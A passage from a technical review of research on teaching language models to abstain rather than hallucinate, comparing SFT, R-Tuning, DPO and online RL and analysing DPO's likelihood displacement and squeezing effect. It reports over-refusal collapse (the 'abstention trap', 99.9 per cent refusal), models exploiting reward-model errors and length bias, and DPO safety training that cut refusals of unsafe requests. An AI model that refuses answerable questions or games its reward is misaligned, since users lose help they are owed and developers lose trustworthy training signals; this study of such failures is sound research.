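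In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) argued that a model trained to give an answer it doesn't know may simply memorise it, which does little harm, but if the model generalises, it learns to make up plausible answers. He concluded that truthfulness requires RL, because RL scores the model's own answers and invented ones are usually wrong. He added that RL can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, and suggested starting with some SFT.

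Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021). When a demonstrator acts on information that the model lacks, the model has to imitate the demonstrator by guessing that information and acting as confidently as if it had seen it. Suppose that a model can narrow down a company's founder to 20 equally likely names. If every training example names the founder, the log-loss is lowest when the model gives each name a probability of 5 per cent and "I don't know" a probability of zero. The model will then always name someone and be wrong 19 times out of 20. Conversely, a model that is better at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will learn to use a calculator more often than it needs to.

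Readers of Goldberg's note raised two good objections. The first was that the argument treats the model's knowledge as fixed, although fine-tuning all the weights can add missing facts. The second was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, SFT models hallucinated less than models further trained with RL from human feedback. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest model. In any case, the RL in that paper rewarded answers that people preferred, which is different from rewarding a model for abstaining when it would be wrong.

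### Training on facts that the model lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects a model. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question 170 times with varying prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

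The model learned unknown facts slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, the model had memorised all the examples and its accuracy on new questions had dropped, with the largest drop when many of the examples were unknown. Long training on known facts alone did little harm.

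Across all the runs, a simple linear formula predicted accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,f_{\text{known}} - 8.3\,f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_{\text{known}}$ is the share of the dataset made up of known examples that the model has learned so far, and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ is the same share for unknown examples. When the dataset contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered fell from 95.6 per cent at the early peak to 55.8 per cent at the fiftieth pass. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training data, though less steeply.

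Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to give answers without a basis in its knowledge. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't directly test the table above. In the runs where they report how often the model answered, it answered every question both early and late in training, so abstentions could not decrease. The model did make more errors about facts it had known. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a different explanation, in which newly learned names become more likely even in irrelevant contexts. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one model and short factual questions.

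Training only on facts that the model always got right gave an accuracy of 40.5 per cent, compared with 43.6 per cent for training on facts that it got right some of the time. The paper's results therefore do not support simply training on what the model knows best.

### What a model says when it has to guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what models guess when a question is unfamiliar. When a model can't connect a question to its answer during finetuning, it can still lower the loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this "blind guess" whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

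They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C, whatever the correct answer was.

In the most informative experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models on three versions of TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. When every example gave the correct answer, the model answered unfamiliar questions wrongly. When the unfamiliar examples were labelled "I don't know", the model said so more often as questions became less familiar. The third version had the same number of "I don't know" labels, but assigned at random, and the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The labels therefore had to be on unfamiliar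 questions for the model to learn when to abstain.

RL followed the same pattern. If a model is right with probability $p$, and the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention are $r_c$, $r_w$ and $r_a$, answering has the higher expected reward when

$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

Two reward functions gave 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but they scored abstentions differently. The first gave −3 for abstaining, so answering had the higher expected reward whenever the model had any chance of being right, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. The second gave 0 for abstaining, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right was above 0.6, and the model learned to abstain.

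These results support Schulman's and Goldberg's diagnosis but not the claim that RL is necessary. The model learned to abstain through SFT once the labels matched its knowledge, while RL taught it to guess when the reward did not favour abstaining.

### Labels built from the model's own answers

The obvious remedy is to question the model before writing the dataset. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had the model answer every training question once. The correct answer to each question was then labelled "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not, and the model was trained on these labelled answers with ordinary SFT.

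The R-Tuning paper measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. For LLaMA-13B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, average precision was 51.93 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.87 per cent with R-Tuning. The same model gained 13.2 and 10.0 points in two tests on subjects left out of training. The other gains were all below 2.5 points, and R-Tuning did worse in two of the twelve comparisons. R-Tuned models also refused 87 to 99 per cent of unanswerable questions, compared with 1 to 35 per cent for models with ordinary fine-tuning. A model that refused every question would score 100 per cent on this measure, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

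Gekhman and colleagues tried a similar remedy on a dataset in which half the facts were unknown, replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". At the early peak, this removed far more wrong answers than right ones, reducing wrong answers from 57.0 to about 22 per cent of all questions and right answers from 43.0 to about 36 per cent. Further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

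The labels are still only estimates. A single wrong answer may be bad luck, and a model that picks at random among four options will get at least one of ten attempts right 94 per cent of the time. Researchers also disagree about whether the behaviour transfers to other subjects. Zhang, Diao and colleagues call it a general skill, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites later work in which abstention learned from instruction data transferred poorly and was eroded by further fine-tuning.

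### SFT, DPO and RL compared

Abstaining more often reduces errors even if a model chooses which questions to skip at random. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models, one that answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, and another that answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05 per cent of all questions, against 8 per cent for the second, but it is nearly useless. The second might also do just as well on the 5 per cent of questions it is most confident about.

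In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several training methods on the same models. Their own method is RL with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so abstaining has the higher expected reward when the model is less than 50 per cent likely to be right. For their version of R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each question and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was right. The table gives averages over four sets of questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also received retrieved documents. The abstention rates and the last column can be calculated from the published scores.

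| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| SFT on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | 41% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 45% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% | 45% |
| DPO, third round with new pairs | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 58% |
| DPO, fourth round | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% | 49% |
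| RL, no credit for abstaining | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

SFT on correct answers eliminated abstention, as the argument implies. RL also eliminated it when abstaining earned no more reward than a wrong answer. The model trained with TruthRL gave by far the fewest wrong answers, while still giving more right answers than the untrained model.

Without retrieved documents, R-Tuning and TruthRL abstained about equally often, on 46.6 and 48.5 per cent of questions, which makes them easier to compare. Of the questions they answered, R-Tuning got 37 per cent right and TruthRL 60 per cent. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for the same Llama model on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, where 57 per cent of answers were right with R-Tuning and 75 per cent with TruthRL's reward.

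Two other differences confound this comparison of SFT with RL. If a model gets a question right once in 256 attempts, Wei's R-Tuning labels train it to answer, while TruthRL's reward trains it to abstain. Wei's SFT and R-Tuning models also trained on answers without reasoning, which seems to have made them stop writing out their reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SFT reduced accuracy from 83.0 to 16.3 per cent. The R-Tuned model abstained on 91.3 per cent of these problems, most of which the original model could solve, while TruthRL abstained on 2.7 per cent.

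DPO gives less consistent results. Gao and colleagues tested a version that builds its preference pairs from how consistently the model answers. On NaturalQuestions, it raised Llama's abstention rate from 6.0 to 30.7 per cent, but the share of given answers that were correct stayed at 41 per cent, so the model abstained more often but was no better at choosing when to abstain. On TriviaQA, it lowered a Qwen model's abstention rate from 17.0 to 1.7 per cent. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports similar variation in models that read images. DPO produced refusal rates between 31.1 and 88.7 per cent depending on the model, compared with 83.9 to 94.9 per cent for SFT and another preference method, ORPO.

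RL can also teach a model to refuse far too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents to search for information. SFT on examples of refusal left their refusal rate at around 10 to 13 per cent, but RL with a reward of just 0.05 for refusing raised it to 99.9 per cent.

Gao and colleagues call this kind of collapse the "abstention trap". The usual RL method samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With TruthRL's reward, an abstention scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model may learn to abstain on questions it could have learned to answer. Once it abstains on every question, all the answers in a group get the same reward and learning stops.

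Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked how much of TruthRL's advantage comes from knowing when to abstain. They took the original models, which had no abstention training, and withheld the answers that scored lowest on a separate confidence measure until the abstention rate matched TruthRL's. With their strongest measure, 84.6 per cent of the withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with 84.3 per cent for TruthRL. TruthRL still made fewer errors, but this was because RL had improved its answers.

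They then trained models only to answer correctly and left abstention to a small classifier that reads each model's internal state. At the same abstention rates, the error rate among answers was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons, so the advantage over it is not decisive. But a developer may not need to teach the model to abstain if a separate program can withhold its doubtful answers.

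### Labels that go out of date

Even accurate labels describe the model as it was before training, and training can make them wrong. In Gao's experiments, RL that rewarded only right answers raised Llama's accuracy on NaturalQuestions from 38.7 to 56.3 per cent. If someone had labelled those questions from the model's first answers, at least 17.6 per cent of them would have had an "I don't know" label that was wrong after training. Training can also make knowledge harder to retrieve, as it did in Gekhman's longest runs, so the model may no longer be able to answer a question that was labelled as known.

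Wei and colleagues tested fixed labels in RL by giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions that the original model had never answered correctly. They scored the results by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. The labels raised the score from 4.5 to 11.7 when the reward otherwise gave no credit for abstaining, but lowered it from 25.6 to 23.2 when added to TruthRL's usual reward. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's changing knowledge. The drop is weak evidence for this, because it is small and the labels also changed the size of the rewards.

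KARL updates its estimate throughout training. If any answer in the current group is right, it treats the question as answerable and penalises abstention. Otherwise it rewards abstention. To avoid the abstention trap, on part of the data the first stage of training gives no credit for abstaining. On NaturalQuestions, Llama trained with KARL answered 42.7 per cent of questions correctly and 16.7 per cent wrongly, compared with 34.9 and 11.5 per cent with TruthRL's reward. The extra right answers outweigh the extra wrong ones if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good, but they may not in medicine.

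Updating the data does not guarantee steady progress: Wei's DPO model got worse in its fourth round despite new pairs. A separate confidence measure can also go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened the model's own signals of confidence. However, refitting the small classifier on the trained model largely preserved the classifier's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, without further training of the language model.

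## What preference optimisation on fixed pairs changes

DPO gave the most erratic results of the methods for teaching abstention. This may be partly because a model can lower the DPO loss in many ways, some of them undesirable.

### A difference between two whole outputs

The DPO loss depends only on how far the log-probabilities of two complete outputs have moved apart, relative to the reference model. Suppose that the reference model gives both outputs a log-probability of −10 and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or 0.69. After some training, the preferred output has fallen to −14 and the rejected one to −30. Then $\Delta_w = -4$ and $\Delta_l = -20$, and the loss is

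$$-\log\sigma\bigl(0.1 \times (-4 + 20)\bigr) = -\log\sigma(1.6) \approx 0.18$$

By the measure that training minimises, this is a large improvement. But the model is now 55 times less likely to write the preferred output than it was before. The rejected output has become about 485 million times less likely, and the loss registers only the gap. Very different outcomes have exactly the same loss:

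| Preferred output | Rejected output | Loss | Preferred output is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | 0.69 | (start) |
| −6 | −22 | 0.18 | 55 times likelier |
| −10 | −26 | 0.18 | as likely as before |
| −14 | −30 | 0.18 | 55 times less likely |
| −40 | −56 | 0.18 | 10 trillion times less likely |

The two outputs began with a probability of about 0.005 per cent each, so lowering both frees very little probability for other outputs. But the same weights produce every output, so an update that makes one refusal less likely may do the same to thousands of similar refusals, which together may have held most of the probability before the update.

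The comparison also doesn't show which part of the rejected output was wrong. In the earlier multiplication example, the rejected solution was "17 × 20 = 320, 17 × 4 = 68, 320 + 68 = 388". Only the first product is wrong, and the last step adds the two products correctly. DPO multiplies the push on every token in both outputs by the same factor, $\beta$ times one minus the current value of $\sigma$, which is 0.05 at the start of the example above and 0.017 at the end. Within the rejected output, the push on a token's score is also proportional to one minus the token's probability, so a confident mistake is initially pushed down less than an unusual but harmless word. If the model wrote 320 with a probability of 0.90, the initial push against it is a tenth of the full strength, while a harmless word with a probability of 0.05 gets 95 per cent.

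With enough pairs, the effect on harmless words can average out, because they appear in both preferred and rejected outputs, while mistakes appear mostly in rejected ones. But an answer that contains "wait, that's wrong" has usually gone wrong at least once, so answers with self-corrections may be rejected more often than error-free ones. DPO would then discourage the correction along with the mistake.

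One remedy is to build pairs that are identical up to the mistake and differ only in what follows, as some self-correction datasets do. Token-level variants of DPO, such as TBPO (2026), try to supply the missing information through the loss by comparing next tokens at a given prefix as well as complete outputs. But if people have only marked one whole answer as better, the preference between tokens still has to come from an assumption or another model.

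Some evidence suggests that token-level scores are hard to learn from a single verdict on a whole response. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of reward model on the same human comparisons of summaries. A model that gave each summary a single score predicted new comparisons better than one that computed its score from token log-probabilities. Measuring those log-probabilities against a reference model, as DPO does, made the predictions even less accurate.

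### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the preferred output's probability *likelihood displacement*. They define it as a decrease in both the preference loss over a dataset and the average log-probability of the preferred outputs. They call it benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

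Earlier researchers had attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, interactions between many training examples, or the SFT stage before DPO. To test whether any of these was necessary, Razin and colleagues randomly chose a statement that a model can agree or disagree with in one token, then ran DPO on that single prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. The table shows the average over ten runs, at the point where the preferred token's probability had fallen furthest.

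| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gained, same meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" | |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no" | yes, Yeah |
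| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure" | Maybe, No, Never |

The displacement was harmless when the two tokens were opposites, since the model still agreed and just spelled its answer differently, but when they meant nearly the same thing, the model could end up answering the opposite of both. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". The same thing happened in models without an SFT stage and with IPO, a close relative of DPO.

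A model turns the prefix into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and holds a similar list for every token in the vocabulary. It scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the hidden state and that token's list. To widen the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected tokens, a preference optimisation update moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the tokens are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the remaining difference may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

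Two made-up dimensions are enough to show it. Let the first stand for disagreement and the second for emphasis. The lists for "No" and "Never" differ only in emphasis, so the update moves the hidden state towards less emphasis and leaves disagreement alone. Suppose that it moves four units in that direction:

| Token | List | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
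| No (preferred) | (2, 0.5) | −2 | 85% | 47% |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 1.5) | −6 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | 0 | 13% | 53% |

"No" has become much more likely relative to "Never", and the loss depends only on that relative change. "Yes" ends up the most likely word because it was the least emphatic. In a real model, the lists also change during training, which helps the preferred token, so whether displacement occurs depends on which effect is stronger.

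For longer outputs, the hidden states themselves matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a score for how likely a pair is to cause displacement. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the positions of the preferred output, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score, which they call CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The CHES score is high when the model represents the two outputs similarly. Its derivation is considerably simplified because it describes only the immediate effect of an update and treats the hidden states as if training could set them freely. The score still worked well in practice. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a standard preference dataset by CHES and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred outputs lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and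 gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits between the two texts, predicted almost nothing.

Their most worrying experiment used ordinary safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each wrote two answers to each unsafe request in a set. A judge model preferred refusals to compliant answers, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it reduced Llama's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

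The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70 per cent of the requests both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs repeated the "No" and "Never" experiment on a larger scale. Pairs of two compliant answers also did damage, but pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer had lower similarity scores. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term that directly rewards the preferred output also prevented the fall in refusals, though it raised them less than filtering did.

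The models had written these pairs themselves just before training, so outputs from other sources did not cause the failure. The failure is not inevitable, since developers have used DPO successfully for years. Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often benign when many answers are acceptable and riskier when few are. They suggest that this is why DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics benchmarks, where almost any answer that gains probability at the expense of a right one is wrong. Pairs that teach self-correction may be especially prone to displacement, because a repaired solution and an unrepaired one share most of their text.

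### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced the lost probability to a different cause, which they call the *squeezing effect*. SFT only raises the probability of outputs, whereas DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected one. Pushing a token down lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most, and the rest can lose probability even though the loss doesn't target them.

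The table shows a single large update to a model that chooses between four tokens, where D is the rejected token and B the preferred one. The first version of the update only pushes against D, and the second adds an equal push in favour of B.

| Token | Before | D pushed down | D pushed down, B pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| B (preferred) | 20% | 9.2% | 65.1% |
| C | 9% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
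| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.04% | 0.06% |

In the middle column, D had only 1 per cent to lose, but A gained 17 points, nearly all of them from B and C. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. The effect is stronger when the model is already confident and when the rejected token was already unlikely. They use this to explain why pairs from another source cause trouble. The model tends to give such outputs little probability, and lowering it further shifts probability to whatever was already most likely, which may be a repeated phrase.

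The last column shows Razin and colleagues' objection. In the setting that Ren and Sutherland analyse, where hidden states stay fixed and outputs are one token long, the push in favour of the preferred token exactly offsets the squeeze. A and C keep their scores, B's rises and D's falls, so B cannot lose probability. Razin and colleagues prove this in general and conclude that squeezing does not fully explain displacement, because an explanation must also include how the hidden states change.

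Ren and Sutherland think the two analyses agree well, but note that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes act on longer texts. This seems a fair way to reconcile them. After the first token where two answers differ, the model conditions on different prefixes, so the upward and downward pushes act on different distributions. How far they offset each other depends on how similarly the network treats the two prefixes, and the similarity score is meant to measure something close to this.

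The two accounts give different advice. The squeezing account favours rejected outputs to which the model assigns high probability, such as its own, while the similarity account favours pairs that differ clearly. The refusal experiment supports the similarity account, at least in that case. Its rejected outputs were the model's own. Squeezing alone would seem to move probability towards the model's usual replies, which were mostly refusals, but the model refused less.

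A fall in the probability of preferred outputs is also not a reliable sign that training has gone wrong. In the experiments in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, the preferred outputs in the original dataset became less likely in every run, including those that produced much better models. Lanchantin and colleagues found that preferred outputs barely lost probability in their online training on mathematics, and that adding an SFT term, which can protect against displacement, did not help there. Testing whether a model has learned to refuse or to correct itself requires sampling from it.

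### Outputs that appear in no pair

DPO's reference model is supposed to keep the trained model from drifting too far. Song and colleagues (2024), whose argument Swamy and colleagues summarise, proved that this protection depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the dataset represents the outputs the model might write. The loss compares the two models only on outputs in the dataset, so it doesn't change if training makes some other output 10,000 times more likely.

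Online RL usually applies its KL penalty to the model's own samples. If an output has become 10,000 times more likely than it was under the reference model, it adds $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2, to the penalty each time the model generates it. The penalty therefore grows as an unwanted output becomes more common, even if nobody anticipated that output when building the dataset. Offline methods need much broader data for the same guarantee.

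Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the difference between offline and online training, but give reasons to doubt that it explains all of it. Adding a penalty on the model's own samples to DPO narrows the gap but does not close it. SimPO, an offline method with no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. In their own comparisons, the gap remained even though the offline and online runs used the same form of regularisation.

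Coverage may also limit which behaviours DPO can introduce. In informal tests in 2026, DPO failed to teach a model to talk like a pirate, then partly succeeded with a different prompt and a larger model. These changes may have made pirate speech likely enough for DPO to increase it by widening the gap between preferred and rejected outputs. Pirate speech is not a generation-time behaviour, so the early failure suggests that DPO can fail even on behaviours that SFT teaches easily.

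### Fixed pairs against fresh ones

The most direct way to find out how much fixed pairs limit training is to keep the loss the same and refresh the pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. For everyday requests, they sampled several answers and used a reward model to pair the best with the worst. The offline run used pairs written by the starting model. In the other runs, the model writing the answers was replaced with the latest version every 100, 10 or 5 updates, or after every update. They also tested GRPO, the usual online RL method, which scores each answer against the others in its group.

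Math500 is a set of competition problems, and the AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for length.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| DPO, offline | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | not tested | not tested |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
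| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | not tested | 78.7% | 58.5% |
| DPO, online | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half the improvement of online training in mathematics. On everyday requests it achieved nearly half according to one judge and a quarter according to the other, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the judge. Among the runs that refreshed their data during training, the differences were mostly small. In mathematics, data up to 100 updates old worked as well as new data. Refreshing only every 100 updates was too unstable for everyday requests, where 32 updates already used up the whole set of prompts.

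Since the starting model wrote the offline pairs, this gap comes from letting a model's own data go out of date. All the DPO runs used the same loss, and online DPO did at least as well as GRPO on these tests. The usual way of running DPO, on fixed pairs, was therefore worse than either method with fresh samples, but the results don't show that DPO itself is worse than RL.

Online training has its own drawbacks. Answers to everyday requests grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose the final version of each model. Online DPO on everyday requests also reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. When they trained on everyday requests and maths together, the model improved on both.

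The gap may also shrink as models grow. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models to read two to five programs and pick the one that works, after a long chain-of-thought but without running any code. With 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO was 23.3 percentage points more accurate than offline DPO. With 14 billion, it was 6.7 points more accurate, and DPO used about a fifth as much compute per update. When the wrong programs were nearly right, the 14-billion-parameter DPO model was about as accurate as the GRPO one (67.6 against 66.8 per cent).

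Much of the gap at the small size arose because the DPO model often failed to write a readable verdict, so it is weak evidence about the model's judgement. The 1.5-billion-parameter DPO model gave a readable verdict in only 43 per cent of cases, and unreadable ones counted as wrong. Its overall score was about 21 per cent, below the 32 per cent expected from random picking. About half of the readable verdicts were right, which is no worse than GRPO's overall 44 per cent, although the readable cases may have been easier. Failing to finish with an answer is itself a generation-time failure, and preference training on fixed pairs seems to have caused it or left it uncorrected, though the larger models recovered.

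Venkatkrishna and colleagues disagree with Lanchantin and colleagues about occasional refreshing. They tested a version of GRPO that samples a large batch of answers and makes several updates on it before sampling again. At 14 billion parameters, it scored only 1.4 points more than offline DPO and cost over four times as much. They attribute the disagreement to the long reasoning traces in their experiments and to their changes to GRPO. Another difference is that Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed DPO but not GRPO, which relies more heavily on samples from the current model, so both findings may be right.

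In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared offline and online DPO on EuroLLM-9B. The model answered prompts in several European languages, and an external reward model was used to choose the preference pairs. On a set of Danish tests, offline DPO improved the model by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more. They argue that online training lets the model exploit the reward model's errors. When the model produces an answer that the reward model overrates, it learns to write more answers like it, which the reward model then scores too. With a fixed dataset, the reward model's errors affect training only once.

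*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* found this mechanism in its experiments. The model that judged the outputs became less accurate as the trained model moved away from the data it had learned from, and both offline and online training eventually made the outputs worse. But this cannot fully explain the Danish result, since Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model and saw large gains. What the two groups measured may matter more, because the Danish tests cover skills such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, which a reward for pleasing answers need not improve. Zhang and colleagues tested one model in one language, with 16 answers to each prompt online and 64 offline, and call the result suggestive.

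### Why fresh samples help

The advantage of online training is easy to explain in mathematics, where a checker can grade any new answer, so each round adds information that the original pairs did not contain. The advantage is harder to explain when the grades come from a reward model trained on the same human comparisons as offline DPO, because sampling more text from the model adds no new human judgement.

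Swamy and colleagues showed that learning a reward model and running RL on it gives the same final model as learning directly from the pairs, provided that the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same set of preferences and both training stages find their best solution. In their experiments, online training still did better. They fine-tuned Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise posts with offline and online DPO, using the same comparisons and starting model for both. The online version sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. Its win rate against reference summaries was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline version's, with both large and small datasets.

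In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, researchers at Google DeepMind had already tried to rule out the obvious explanations. They used a large preference model in place of human raters, so they could label any text they liked. They compared offline and online models that had moved equally far from the starting model, because a model that has changed more has had more chances both to improve and to go wrong.

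They first suspected that the variety of the data explained the gap. To test this, they shuffled everything that an online run had generated and graded, and used it as a fixed dataset. The offline models trained on the same pairs as the online one, but a large gap remained on three of the four tasks. It nearly disappeared on the fourth, which used conversations from a public chatbot comparison site. Only the order had changed, so the gap seems to depend on whether each pair reaches the model at about the time the model would have written it. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin's finding that slightly old data are good enough.

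The second possible explanation was the quality of the answers in the fixed pairs. To test this, the starting model was trained on a fixed dataset built from the outputs of the finished online model, which wrote much better answers. The starting model improved only slightly and remained far worse than the online model. A model may learn little from a comparison of two excellent answers if it would have written neither. Fixed pairs worked better when they were close to what the starting model would produce.

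The gap between the online and offline models was not explained by how well they told good answers from bad either. A model trained with DPO can be used as a judge by checking which of two answers has gained more probability. By this test, the offline models picked the better answer in the original dataset 60 to 70 per cent of the time, while the online models did slightly worse than chance, yet the online models wrote better answers. Accuracy on preference pairs, which developers commonly watch during DPO training, can therefore rise without any improvement in what the model writes. The gap also persisted in larger models, unlike in the code-judging experiments, though the researchers used an older family of models.

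The DeepMind researchers concluded that sampling from the current model is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not explain how it helps. They propose that the benefit comes from tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one, a difference they call a *generation–verification gap*. They give the example of a maze, where checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right direction at every junction.

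On this account, the reward model uses the limited comparisons available to learn a fairly simple rule for judging outputs. RL then only has to search among models that are best according to some simple rule, while offline training searches among all possible models. In theorems like those on imitation, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If there were a thousand simple rules and a million possible models, finding the right rule would take about half as many comparisons as finding the right model directly ($\log 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ against $\log 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$). The candidates can't be counted this neatly for real networks, and Swamy and colleagues rely instead on the observation that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first.

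Several of their results are consistent with this. Reward models much smaller than the summariser identified good summaries about as well as reward models of the summariser's size, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively easy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training made almost no difference, so the benefit of online training did not come from the number of samples.

The hypothesis also implies that online training should stop helping when a summary is no harder to write than to judge. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the second test, they kept the normal length but replaced the preferences with a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a specific human-written summary. Judging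 by this measure requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

These are good tests because the hypothesis could have failed them, but the results also fit other explanations. In the first test, a two-word summary leaves little room for early mistakes to affect later words, but a modest dataset can also cover most of the plausible summaries. In the second, the reward model had no information about what a person had written about a new post, and a poor reward model would make online training useless whichever explanation is correct.

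The shuffling experiment is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The shuffled dataset contained all the judge's verdicts, so the offline model could have learned whatever simple rule the judge had learned, yet most of the advantage disappeared. Conversely, fresh samples did not help with the two-word summaries. The most plausible reading is that online training needs both a judge that is better at recognising good answers than the model is at writing them, and samples recent enough that the judge's verdicts apply to what the model is about to write.

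In another of Swamy's results, the original pairs came from the starting model itself. A first round of sampling and ranking was then no better than offline DPO, because both used the same kind of text. A further round, with samples from the DPO-trained model, still improved that model.

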